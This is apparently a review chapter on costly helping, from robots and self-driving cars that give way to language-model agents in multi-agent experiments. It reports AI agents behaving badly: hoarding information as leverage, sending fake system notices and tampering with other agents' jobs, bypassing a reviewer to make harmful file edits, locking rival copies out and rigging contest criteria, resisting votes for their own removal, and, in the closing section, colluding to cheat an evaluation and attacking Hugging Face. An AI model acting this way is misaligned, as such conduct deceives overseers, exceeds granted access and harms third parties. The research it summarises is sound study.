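A person's behaviour, possessions and options can all be misleading about what they want. Suppose a designer wants a household robot to help a man who is trying to stop smoking but still smokes ten cigarettes a day. If the robot infers his reward from this behaviour, it may conclude that he values cigarettes and bring him more. Watching him for longer would not correct the error if he kept smoking, because the robot would still treat a habit he regrets as evidence of what he wants.

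A self-referenced robot would make a different mistake. It could recognise each event accurately but misjudge the event's value to him. If its own reward comes from keeping rooms tidy, it will treat a tidy room as a benefit to him too. It might then throw away the nicotine gum he left on the table and count this as help.

A robot that increases a person's choices might undo precautions that person has taken. If a smoker has locked his cigarettes in a drawer, unlocking it gives him one more option, but he locked it because he wanted fewer. The same applies to a person who blocks a website or asks a friend to hold their money.

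The considerate robot could allow for both possibilities, that he wants to smoke and that he wants to stop. If the designer puts the probability that he wants to smoke at 80%, the weighted average will usually favour leaving the cigarettes within reach. The worst-case version better protects the less likely goal, but it could also let a very unlikely one determine what the robot does. The version that only penalises harm would tend to leave things as they are, which is safer if the robot has misunderstood him but gives him little help.

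Putting more weight on his welfare does not correct any of these errors. Under the rule λ > c/b, a robot that wrongly expects an action to benefit him by 2 points will give up as much as 1 point at λ = 0.5 and as much as 4 points at λ = 2. Greater concern can therefore make the robot give up more for something he doesn't want. None of the four designs has the robot ask him first, although his answer could correct the estimate before the robot acts.

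## People and machines: giving way on the road and choosing a partner

A household robot has time to ask a person what they want before it helps, but a self-driving car on a highway has only a few seconds and must judge what another driver wants from how they move. Letting someone merge delays the car slightly and may save the other driver much more time. Researchers have therefore used driving to study how machines and people help each other at some loss to themselves.

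### Estimating how selfish a driver is

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, treated merging as a game in which each driver maximises a weighted sum of their own reward and the other driver's. The researchers learned these rewards, which cover factors such as delay, comfort and the distance between cars, from recordings of human driving. The weights come from the driver's social value orientation, written as an angle φ, so λ is again tan φ. The angle is negative for a driver who gains from the other's loss.

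The automated car estimates a driver's angle by trying a range of values. For each one, it calculates how a driver with that angle would move and compares this with what the driver is doing. It keeps the closest match and updates it as the encounter continues. In a simulated left turn across traffic, the car waited for two selfish drivers to pass, then turned when a third, more generous driver slowed down.

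The researchers also tested the method on 92 real merges filmed on US Highway 101. The table shows how far the predicted positions were from the real ones, as a fraction of the error in the first row.

| Assumption about drivers | Squared error |
|---|---|
| They treat other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes | 1.00 |
| They respond to one another but are selfish | 0.95 |
| They respond, and each has a fixed orientation | 0.82 |
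| They respond, and their orientation can change | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer assuming that drivers are selfish. But the angle may not measure a lasting trait of the driver. In the paper's main example, a driver starts out selfish, becomes prosocial within a few seconds while dropping back to let another car in, and is selfish again after the merge. A driver who dropped back out of uncertainty would look just as prosocial. The difference hardly matters for predicting the next few seconds, but it would matter if a car used the estimate to decide which drivers deserved courtesy.

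Merging drivers were also more competitive than drivers already on the highway. They may simply have been running out of lane.

### Training cars to make room

Schwarting and colleagues mainly used social value orientation to predict when people would give way. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Toghi, Valiente and colleagues trained automated cars to give way. In their simulation, four automated cars share a highway with simulated human drivers while another vehicle tries to join from a ramp. No vehicle can stop, so the joining vehicle hits a barrier at the end of the ramp if it fails to merge.

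Each automated car learns from this total reward:

total reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × (sin θ × automated cars' reward + cos θ × human drivers' reward)

The angle φ sets how much weight the car gives to others' rewards, and θ divides that weight between automated cars and people. At θ = 45° both groups count equally. A car's own reward rises with its speed and the distance it covers, and falls when it changes its acceleration. A human driver's reward depends on factors such as speed, and counts for less the further away the driver is. A successful merge adds a bonus to the reward of the merging vehicle's group.

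A human-driven vehicle failed to merge in 12.2% of test runs when all four automated cars counted human drivers' rewards, and in 74.4% when only one did. The researchers had designed the scenario so that no car could make enough room alone. Most merges also failed when the automated cars were selfish or cared only about one another (θ = 90°). The latter result is unsurprising, because a car with that setting gets no bonus for letting a person in.

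In a typical successful run, one car slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap, while the other automated cars sped up and used more energy. All of them gave up some of their own reward. The car that slowed down also held up the traffic behind it. Toghi and colleagues found that both automated and human-driven vehicles nevertheless travelled further on average than when the automated cars were selfish. The car that slowed down may still have been worse off, because the average covers all the automated cars.

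The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of giving way. A real driver who can't find a gap can often slow down or wait, but in the simulation every failed merge was a crash. The bonus for merging also had about ten times as much influence on training as the other rewards, so the cars learned mainly to get one vehicle onto the highway, which is easier than weighing many small delays against one another.

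More concern for others was not always better. Toghi and colleagues got the fewest crashes and failed merges with φ somewhere between 0° and 90°, and a follow-up, *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), also reports that neither extreme is best. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) suggests why complete selflessness works badly. A car and a human driver each had to change lanes, and one version of the car valued only the human's reward. It had no reason to reach its own lane, so it started to change lanes, steered back and seemed to move at random. Both vehicles failed more often, possibly because the person could not tell what the car was trying to do.

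### Drivers who take advantage

The drivers in Toghi and colleagues' simulation followed fixed rules, so unlike real drivers, they could not learn to exploit cars that gave way. Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, calculated what would happen to traffic if drivers did exploit them.

In Song's model, a driver deciding whether to cut in front of another car weighs the speed gained against the risk of a collision. The driver expects a human to keep their speed but knows that an automated car will brake, so the risk of cutting in front of an automated car seems close to zero. Drivers are therefore tempted to cut into some gaps in front of automated cars that they would consider too small in front of a person. Each time a driver cuts in, the automated car brakes, and the disturbance can grow into a traffic jam.

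Traffic flowed worst when about 45% of cars were automated. A rough calculation shows why the worst point is near the middle. Human drivers exploit automated cars when the two are next to each other. If a share p of cars is automated and cars mix at random, the chance of this is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%.

Song's automated cars give way to avoid a crash and put no weight on the other driver's reward, but a driver looking for a gap can exploit them, as he can exploit cars that do give it weight. Song's model assumes that people will take advantage, so it gives no evidence of how often they do. Zhang, Wu and Mubbala provide some evidence from a driving simulator, where people were more likely to exploit cautious automated cars. When two vehicles were travelling side by side, people gave way more to aggressive automated cars but made riskier manoeuvres and came closer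 to colliding.

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) is more hopeful. It estimated the payoffs of lane changes from real traffic and modelled how behaviour would change over repeated encounters. In the model, human drivers became more cooperative whatever the share of automated cars. Song's drivers, by contrast, always expect other people not to give way, so they cannot learn to cooperate with one another.

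Whether people exploit machines may also depend on where they live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each person played one game once, with either another person or an AI agent. In one of the games, if the first player trusted the second, the second could either give both players 70 points or keep 100 and leave the first with nothing. Being fair meant giving up 30 points so that the first player gained 70, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.43.

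People in the United States cooperated less with AI agents than with people, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. People in Japan treated both alike. A single choice in an abstract game is very different from driving, where the machine may be carrying a visible passenger who will arrive late.

A car that always gives way can also be difficult for considerate drivers. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), 50 people drove through virtual junctions where they met three kinds of automated car. One always yielded, one never did, and one responded to the person's driving using a model trained on human drivers. People found the responsive car the least stressful and the one that never yielded the most stressful. The car that always yielded made them hesitate most.

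The yielding car crept towards the junction at a constant low speed instead of stopping, so the experiment didn't test generosity alone. Several people couldn't tell whether the car was waiting for them, and one called it pushy. The experiment is better evidence that a car should make its intention clear than that it should yield less.

Waymo has already moved its driverless taxis away from the extreme caution they were known for. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes them changing lanes in a San Francisco tunnel and accelerating hard as soon as lights turn green.

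### What people think of a considerate agent

Most researchers who study automated driving judge a car by measures such as how well it avoids collisions. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) argues that they should also measure how an encounter feels to the human driver. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) took a similar approach in the laboratory, comparing people's opinions of artificial agents with the scores those people earned alongside the agents.

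Their game, Coins, takes place in a small room where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also makes that player lose 2 points. Leaving such a coin alone means giving up 1 point to spare the other player a loss of 2, which is worthwhile for an agent with λ above 0.5.

The researchers trained selfish agents (λ = 0), which took every coin they could, and prosocial agents (λ = 1), which learned to leave the other player's coins alone. To vary skill as well, they made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones, for a total of four agents.

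After each one-minute game, people rated their partner on five-point scales. The ratings for "warm" and "well-intentioned" made up its warmth score, and those for "competent" and "intelligent" its competence score. In the first study, 101 people played 12 games, meeting each agent three times, and said which of each pair they preferred. In the second, 99 people did the same, but with 2 points added to every payoff so that nobody could lose points. In the third, 301 people played once with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. People earned money for their points.

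People rated prosocial agents as much warmer than selfish ones, with averages of 2.52 and 0.75 in the first study. The next table shows how well people's own scores and their ratings of the agents accounted for their preferences. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect fit. The third study used a different measure of fit, so its values are not directly comparable with the others.

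| Study | Preference measured | Fit using the person's score | Fit using warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of two agents they preferred | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2 | The same, with no losses | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Whether to keep the agent or play alone | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Ratings predicted preferences better than scores did in all three studies. Warmth still predicted preferences when the researchers analysed ratings and scores together. In the third study, a rise of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds of keeping the agent by 2.27, compared with 1.47 for the same rise in score. The game did not display a running total, which may explain some of this advantage. People who didn't know their exact score could not base their choice on it, but they could remember a partner that kept taking their coins.

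In the first two studies, people slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent, and in the third, competence made no significant difference. McKee and colleagues had not expected this and left the explanation open. Part of the reason may be that a skilful selfish agent takes more of a person's coins than a clumsy one.

Some participants who took coins from the prosocial agents said afterwards that they felt guilty. They all lived in the United States, where Karpus and colleagues found little guilt about exploiting machines. Watching an agent hold back for a minute may affect people more than learning that it made one cooperative choice.

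### How people decide whether to help

How much people help each other is a benchmark for how much help to expect from a machine. In *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis studied this with an online farming game. They analysed 314 pairs of anonymous players, and each pair played 12 rounds together.

One player collects red vegetables and the other purple ones, and both carry them to a barn. A player's score is the number of vegetables of their own colour that reach the barn, multiplied by the energy they have left. Walking uses energy. The instructions never suggested helping, but a player can pick up a vegetable of the other colour. This uses the helper's energy and adds only to the partner's score.

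People scored about 6 points less in rounds where they helped, and about 30 points more in rounds where their partner helped them. By the rule λ > c/b, helping was worthwhile for anyone who gave a stranger's points more than about a fifth of the weight of their own. This threshold is rough because it comes from a statistical comparison of rounds in which people chose for themselves whether to help.

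The farther a person had to walk to reach one of their partner's vegetables, the less likely they were to help. They helped more when they had more energy left or a bigger backpack. They were also more likely to help if their partner had just helped them. Simulated players that always went to the nearest vegetable did not show the same pattern, so the pattern was probably not just a result of where the vegetables were.

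Two other changes, doubling the energy used per step and letting people see their partner's score, made no detectable difference. People may have compared the options in front of them without paying much attention to how much energy each step used.

Osborn Popp and Gureckis left fitting a cost-benefit model to people's choices for future work, so we don't know from their experiment how accurately a rule like λb > c predicts human helping. The effect of distance fits the rule, but a fixed λ does not explain the effect of a partner's recent help, because helping with the same vegetable takes the same energy and brings the partner the same benefit whether or not the partner has recently helped. To explain that effect, a model would need a λ that rises after receiving help, or a helper who expects help in return.

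Some of the help may have been self-interested. Passing a turn used 5 units of energy, so walking a few steps to a partner's vegetable could use less, at least until the player had to carry it to the barn. Some people may also have helped because they wanted to finish sooner.

### Who should set a car's weight

People in the farming game gave up their own points, but when an automated car gives way, its passenger loses time and may have had no say in the decision. Schwarting and colleagues mention that the user could set the car's orientation. This would respect the passenger's choice, but it would give each passenger a reason to choose a selfish setting and hope that others choose considerate ones.

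Toghi and colleagues' results show how weak the incentive to be considerate could be. When only one automated car cared about human drivers, about three-quarters of merges still failed. A passenger who chose a generous setting in such traffic could lose time, and the merge would usually fail anyway. If the passengers in all four automated cars chose it, most merges would succeed, and each passenger would benefit when their own car needed to merge.

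A company that owns a fleet could solve this problem among its own cars, but it might have little reason to care about anyone else's. It could set θ so that its cars made room for one another and ignored human drivers. Toghi and colleagues gave equal weight to automated and human-driven vehicles because both carry people or goods, but a taxi company competing for customers might not weight them equally.

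There is therefore a fairly strong case for a public authority to set the minimum weight that a car must give to other people. Every passenger would lose a little time in some encounters and gain it back in others, and no company could attract customers by selling a car that gave others less. The minimum would have to cover everyone on the road, including people in older cars that will never give way in return.

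The authority would also have to decide whose delays to count. Suppose giving way delays the passenger by 2 seconds and saves the merging driver 10. If nobody else is affected, the car should give way when λ is above 0.2. If six cars behind lose a second each, the net benefit to others falls to 4 seconds and the threshold rises to 0.5. With more than eight cars behind, giving way would waste more time than it saved, so the car should not do it even if it counted everyone's time equally.

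A single fixed weight would still be a poor substitute for judgement. People in the farming game helped more when they had more to spare, and a car could do the same. An empty taxi on its way to its next customer loses little by waiting, and most of that loss falls on the company. A car taking someone to hospital has much less to spare. But if passengers could declare themselves in a hurry, many would do so on every trip, so a lower setting for emergencies would need some kind of check.

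If drivers knew that every automated car had to follow a minimum weight, they could also learn to exploit it. The authority could let a car stop making room for a driver who repeatedly cut in, much as people in the farming game helped less when their partner had not helped. The car would still have to brake to avoid a collision. Avoiding collisions should be a separate requirement that neither a passenger nor a company can trade for speed.

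Giving way may endanger passengers as well as delay them. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving automated cars in California. In 57% of them, a human driver ran into the back of the automated car, often because it did something the driver had not expected. Braking suddenly to let a stranger merge could cause the same kind of crash. It is reasonable to ask passengers to accept a few seconds' delay as part of sharing the road, as they already do at traffic lights, but a company should need their consent before its cars take physical risks for other people's convenience.

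## Language-model agents: does help survive when it has a price?

The designer of an automated car can make it more considerate by changing an angle in its reward, but an agent built on a large language model has no such setting. How readily it helps depends on its training and its prompt. The model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and behave well. To turn the model into an agent, someone writes a prompt that describes a situation and the actions available, such as sending a message or editing a file.

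Language-model agents usually don't learn while they work. Losing a point doesn't make an agent less likely to repeat the action that lost it, unless it reads about the loss in its own notes. Environment reward therefore has to mean whatever is scored in the agent's task, such as jobs finished or points kept. Researchers can still measure what an agent gives up (c) and what another gains (b), and the rule λ > c/b still shows how much weight (λ) on the other's gain the agent's choices would imply.

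### Help that costs nothing

If an agent loses nothing by helping, any λ above zero should be enough to make it help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this on eight models from 2025. Ten copies of one model acted as agents and had 20 rounds to complete tasks worth $10,000 each. Every task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agents held each piece, and agents could send unlimited messages. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy, so it lost nothing. It also gained nothing, because its revenue came only from the tasks it completed itself. The prompt told all ten agents to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue.

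A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted on time completed 204 tasks. Agents based on OpenAI's o3 completed 34, while those based on the weaker o3-mini completed 103. Across the eight models, general ability was almost uncorrelated with the number of tasks completed (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

A group can score badly because its agents won't help or because they are bad at the task. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the right requests and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

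| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Three OpenAI models (o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini) did very well when they didn't have to help one another and badly when they did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting.

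The agents' private notes support this reading for o3. It mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage in about 39% of its notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did in theirs. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had nothing to bargain over.

The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. In normal play it answered 95% of requests, and its total fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests. More requests should not lower the total if the agents are willing to help. But the agents may have been unable to keep up with so many at once, in which case the test measured their ability to handle requests as well as their willingness to help.

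Yadav and colleagues then paid agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the value of a task. The o3 agents completed about 100 tasks, up from 34, and GPT-5-mini's total rose by 75%. A selfish agent would also share for that bonus, so the improvement doesn't show concern for others. But a plain instruction to ask, send and submit, with no bonus, also raised o3's total by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. The agents may therefore have withheld some pieces because they misunderstood the game.

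### Help that uses up turns

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies a setting where helping competes with the helper's own work. Two agents, A and B, have separate tasks in a shared code repository. A's tasks need changes to files that B owns and A cannot edit. A is supposed to send these changes to a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding after two warm-up tasks. B can still edit its own files, so it could make the changes for A. B earns nothing for doing so, and A can never help B in return, because B's tasks need only B's files.

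B often helped anyway. It made the change in about 70% of tasks when both agents ran on GPT-6-Luna and in 29% when both ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The DeepSeek and Gemini models fell in between. B almost never refused outright. When it didn't help, it usually either approved the change without making it or did nothing.

In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-Luna, the researchers varied how many turns B had for each task:

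| B's turns per task | Instruction to help | Tasks in which B did the favour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 86% |
| 8 | No | 43% |
| 4 | No | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 87% |

With four turns and no instruction, B completed 98% of its own tasks. The last row shows that four turns were enough to help as well, so B had stopped helping because it put its own task first. Adding one sentence to the prompt reversed the whole effect of the shortage of turns.

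Helping A was also a smaller sacrifice for B than it may seem, because using a turn to help lowers B's score only if B then runs out of turns before it finishes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how B responds to a risk of loss than of whether it would accept a guaranteed loss.

The favours also defeated the purpose of the review. The access rules allowed B to edit its own files, but the reviewer was there to protect other teams whose services used those files. In some tasks, the obvious change broke an absent team's service, although a safe change would have helped A just as much. About 44% of favours in these tasks did harm. The rate reached 75% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and was close to zero with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which usually found the safe change.

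Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86% to 61%. B still saw A's requests in a shared channel and volunteered. Telling agents to edit only the files their own tasks needed ended the favours but left A stuck. Reporting which edit had broken another team's tests was a better compromise. In the tasks where the obvious change did harm, it reduced the share of favours that were harmful from 44% to 21%, while the number of favours rose slightly.

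### Points the agent could have kept

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) compared two kinds of giving between agents. In one, an agent could do another a favour and still finish with a full score, while in the other, giving always reduced the giver's own total.

Eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points. It must give all ten away in the costless version, but can keep as many as it likes in the other. Chen ran both versions on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

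Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to a member of its own group minus the number it gives to a member of the other group. When agents could keep nothing and had no history, showing GPT-4.1-mini the group names increased its favouritism by 6.2 points. When it could keep points, the increase was only 1.8. The increase shrank in all 12 OpenAI models that responded strongly to group names when they could keep nothing, and the median fell from about 6 points to about 2.

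By contrast, the ten rounds of history increased GPT-4.1-mini's favouritism more when it could keep points (by 3.8 points) than in the costless version (by 0.4). In the costless version, many models were already giving nearly everything to their own group because of its name, so history could add little.

The amount agents kept is the more important result for costly helping. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, while most models given a history kept 2.8 or fewer. As with zero-sum gifts, an agent giving purely for the recipient's sake would need a λ above 1, and ten rounds of play seem unlikely to have raised it that far.

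Chen explains the results as conformity, with agents copying what they have seen their group do. To test this, Chen replaced the real history with scripted ones. If each group had favoured itself, agents favoured their own group. If everyone had split points evenly, favouritism almost disappeared. If the agent's own group had favoured the other one, all 18 models did the same. GPT-6-Astra had split points evenly in nearly every live game, but after a history of groups favouring themselves, it gave its own group 5.6 more points than the other. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, because it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

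The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording, especially in smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini.

### Giving up its own work

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put agents in situations closer to a job than games played for points, which have no use outside the game. In three simulated workplaces, one agent held all of a resource it needed for its own work, and another agent had none. The agents had no instructions to share or to compete.

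In the first workplace, the helper had six 18-minute computing jobs and just enough time to finish them. The other agent had six 3-minute jobs and could run them only if the helper cancelled some of its own. In the second, the helper had the capacity to run six batches of software tests. If it gave up the capacity for one and a half of them, the other agent's backlog of 12 smaller batches could be cleared. In the third, the helper had money for six purchases, and by giving up one it could pay for all eight items on the other agent's list.

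| Helper | Share of its computing jobs given up | Sessions in which it gave test capacity | Sessions in which it paid for the other's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19% | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 98% | 4% |
| Average | 22% | 81% | 12% |

The 22% average in the first workplace is about 1.3 jobs out of six. This is more help than it sounds, because cancelling one job frees roughly enough time for everything the other agent wants to run.

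The last two columns are hard to reconcile with any fixed weight on others. If we count batches and items, c/b is 1/8 in both workplaces, so a helper with a given λ should give in both or in neither. GPT-5.5 gave in 95% of sessions in one and 3% in the other. Differences in the instructions may explain much of this gap. Cassel and colleagues told the testing agent to do "what the situation calls for", but told the purchasing agent to complete its assigned task and warned it that money it moved would not be available for its own items. They did not vary the instructions separately from the workplace, so this explanation remains a guess.

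Help also depended on which model the recipient was said to be. In the purchasing task, Opus 4.8 paid in 55% of sessions when the prompt identified the other agent as Opus 4.8, and in 21% when it identified it as GPT-5.5. The other agent's actual model made almost no difference. Recipients also had to ask for help. In the computing task, Grok asked in only 23% of runs, compared with at least 86% for the other models, and it received the least help.

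Some recipients tried to take what they needed. Gemini sent ten fake system notices instructing helpers to cancel their jobs, though the helpers generally recognised them as fake. It also tampered with jobs more than any other model. The researchers discarded 46 of the 500 computing runs because of suspicious results, which makes comparisons between models less certain.

In another experiment, Opus 4.8 reviewed conversations in which one AI agent insulted another, and could either step in or let them continue. The prompt stated how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in, and the researchers varied this number. In three of the six conversations, Opus always stepped in when the number was zero or one, but did so 48% of the time at 30 and 18% at 200. In the other three, it stepped in at least 80% of the time at every number. The burden of stepping in fell mostly on the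 agents in the unreviewed conversations, so the experiment tests how Opus weighs others against one another, not self-sacrifice.

Cassel and colleagues describe what they measured only as apparent regard for another's welfare. In the purchasing task, one department owned both desks, so buying eight items instead of one might simply have been good service to the employer. In some of its reasoning, Opus also treated both desks as copies of itself with nothing to compete over. The helper's task suffered, but the agent may therefore not have seen this as losing anything to somebody else.

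### Voting for its own removal

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a simulation with higher stakes, in which an agent can lose its place in its group. Five agents share a lake, and each needs seven fish per round. In the harshest version, the lake can sustain a catch of only 28, enough for four agents. The agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, including laws that permanently remove a member.

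Agents drafted many laws to remove members but rarely passed them. In the harshest version, agents voted for such a law 6% of the time when it would remove them and 18% of the time when it would spare them. Many of these laws would remove several members at once, so some of the opposition may have been reasonable.

Rehm then asked eight models to vote on a law that removed one agent, keeping the situation fixed and changing only the note that came with it. With no note, agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% when the lake could not feed everyone. That fits the rule λb > c, since leaving helps nobody when there is enough food. But under the same scarcity, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Rehm concludes that the models have almost no stable disposition to sacrifice themselves.

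Agents were also much more willing to approve a removal when they didn't know whom it would affect. In a related test, a removal law got 8% of votes when a preview named the agent who would go, and 55% when the law would take effect later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters described the removal in their own words, so they had not overlooked it. In the live games, starting the community with a reserve of fish almost eliminated proposals to remove anyone, because agents could share the reserve instead.

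### Conflicting instructions

Sometimes two agents cannot both succeed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes trials in which three copies of a Claude model, at first unaware of one another, each had instructions to convert the same program to a different programming language. They soon began undoing one another's work, and many tried to shut the others out.

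Some runs ended by force, some ended when all but one agent gave up, and some were never resolved. In others, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, agreed to a truce and often asked a person to decide. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out. But the stronger models often locked other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so more capable models were not reliably more restrained.

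In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned their own assignments, giving up more than any helper in the purchasing experiment did. But the users who assigned those tasks had not agreed to the contest, and one agent had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured its own version. Asking a person to resolve the conflict was probably the better outcome, even though it left every task unfinished for a while.

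### Changing generosity from the inside

So far, researchers have changed a model's behaviour by changing what it reads. They can also directly change its activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces while processing text.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B in the Dictator Game. One player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Llama gave away 46% with a neutral prompt, 49% when the prompt described it as generous and 22% when it described it as selfish. People give about 28% on average.

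The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features that are easier to interpret. They selected the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, about one in 4,000 of the total. To test whether these features affected giving, they kept the generous prompt but set some of the features to the values they had under the selfish one. Changing 328 features that were relatively more active in tasks requiring step-by-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a similar number of features linked to quicker, more associative judgements reduced it by only 1 point.

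They then combined features from both groups into a steering vector, a fixed change to the model's activations, and applied it under a neutral prompt. The vector also worked in other games. In the Trust Game, where a player invests money with a partner who may return some of it, average investment rose from 16% to 43% with the vector and fell to 3% when they reversed it. Answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed, so the vector did not simply make the model produce larger numbers.

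It is less clear that the vector represents concern for others. A selfish player may invest in the Trust Game if it expects a good return. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The generous direction of the vector raised the lowest offer the model would accept. An agent that only added some of the other player's reward to its own would accept any positive offer, since rejecting it hurts both. The vector therefore seems closer to representing a preference for even splits.

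In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built their vector from answers to 50 moral dilemmas instead of from a game. They ran another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, on altruistic and non-altruistic answers and took the average difference in its activations between the two sets. Adding three times this difference raised Qwen's giving in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55 out of $100. Subtracting it to reduce giving worked poorly, and at higher strengths Qwen began to offer more again, so selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model.

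Steering could also change the model's words more than its choices. In one game, Qwen had cost another player $100 and could decide how much to repay. When Qwen was steered at the strongest setting, a second language model rated its answers as three times as altruistic as before, but its payment rose by only 50%. Anyone who judged Qwen by its explanations would have overestimated the change in what it paid.

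Sun and Zhang made another vector for how generous the model expects others to be. It changed Qwen's predictions about other players more than the altruism vector did, so the two vectors are at least partly separate. This separation could be useful in a Stag Hunt, where an agent may not join the hunt because it doesn't value its partner's reward or because it doubts that its partner will join.

### Do hypothetical points measure sacrifice?

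Llama, a language model, cannot spend the money it keeps in the Dictator Game. The points in a language model's game are usually just words in a prompt, and its answer changes nothing after the game ends. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, is trained to increase its points, so giving them away works against the process that shapes its behaviour.

The even splits are one reason for doubt. In one-for-one transfers like these, an agent with a fixed λ should keep everything or give everything away, unless λ is exactly 1. But Llama gave 46%, and GPT-6-Astra usually split points evenly. Either a strong dislike of inequality or a habit of continuing a familiar kind of text in the most usual way could produce this, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

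The answers can also depend on details that should not matter. In Chen's costless version, agents could not keep any points whether or not the prompt said so, but deleting the words "you receive nothing either way" reduced the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side from more than half to a quarter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing only the nominal size of the payoffs also changed how much models cooperated. However, Chen got similar results with GPT-4.1-mini whether it was dividing 4 coins or 100.

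Models' self-reports are also a poor guide to how they act. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% of the maximum on average, but picked the altruistic option in 65.6% of forced choices. A test of their implicit associations did not predict those choices either.

One response is to attach consequences to the points. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), some prompts told the model that its final number of tokens would determine how many extra processor cores the recipient got, or how strongly someone would steer the recipient towards helpful behaviour. For human recipients, each token stood for $10. It is easier to imagine a model caring about these stakes than about points alone, but it still learns of them only from the prompt. If it doubts that anyone will provide the cores, the choice is as hypothetical as before.

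A good reply to this doubt is that costly helping requires only a fall in environment reward. If an agent cancels its owner's computing jobs so that another agent can run its jobs, the owner loses the results whether or not the jobs mattered to the model. An agent that gives away part of a budget described in a prompt could do the same with a real budget. By this standard, the workplace experiments come much closer to measuring sacrifice than the Dictator Game does, although their jobs and purchases were also invented for the test.

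The workplace results give little reason to expect that an agent's willingness to give away points predicts what it would do with its owner's resources. GPT-5.5 almost always chose to give in one workplace and almost never in another with the same ratio of cost to benefit, so a single average from a points game would have mispredicted its behavior in at least one of them. A stronger test needs a loss outside the simulation, such as the real evaluation scores that some of OpenAI's agents gave up in July 2026.

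## Agents that gave up their own scores: the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity evaluation. Instead, they contacted one another and tried to cheat on it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. While looking for a way to cheat, some agents risked failing their own tasks to find information that could help only the others.

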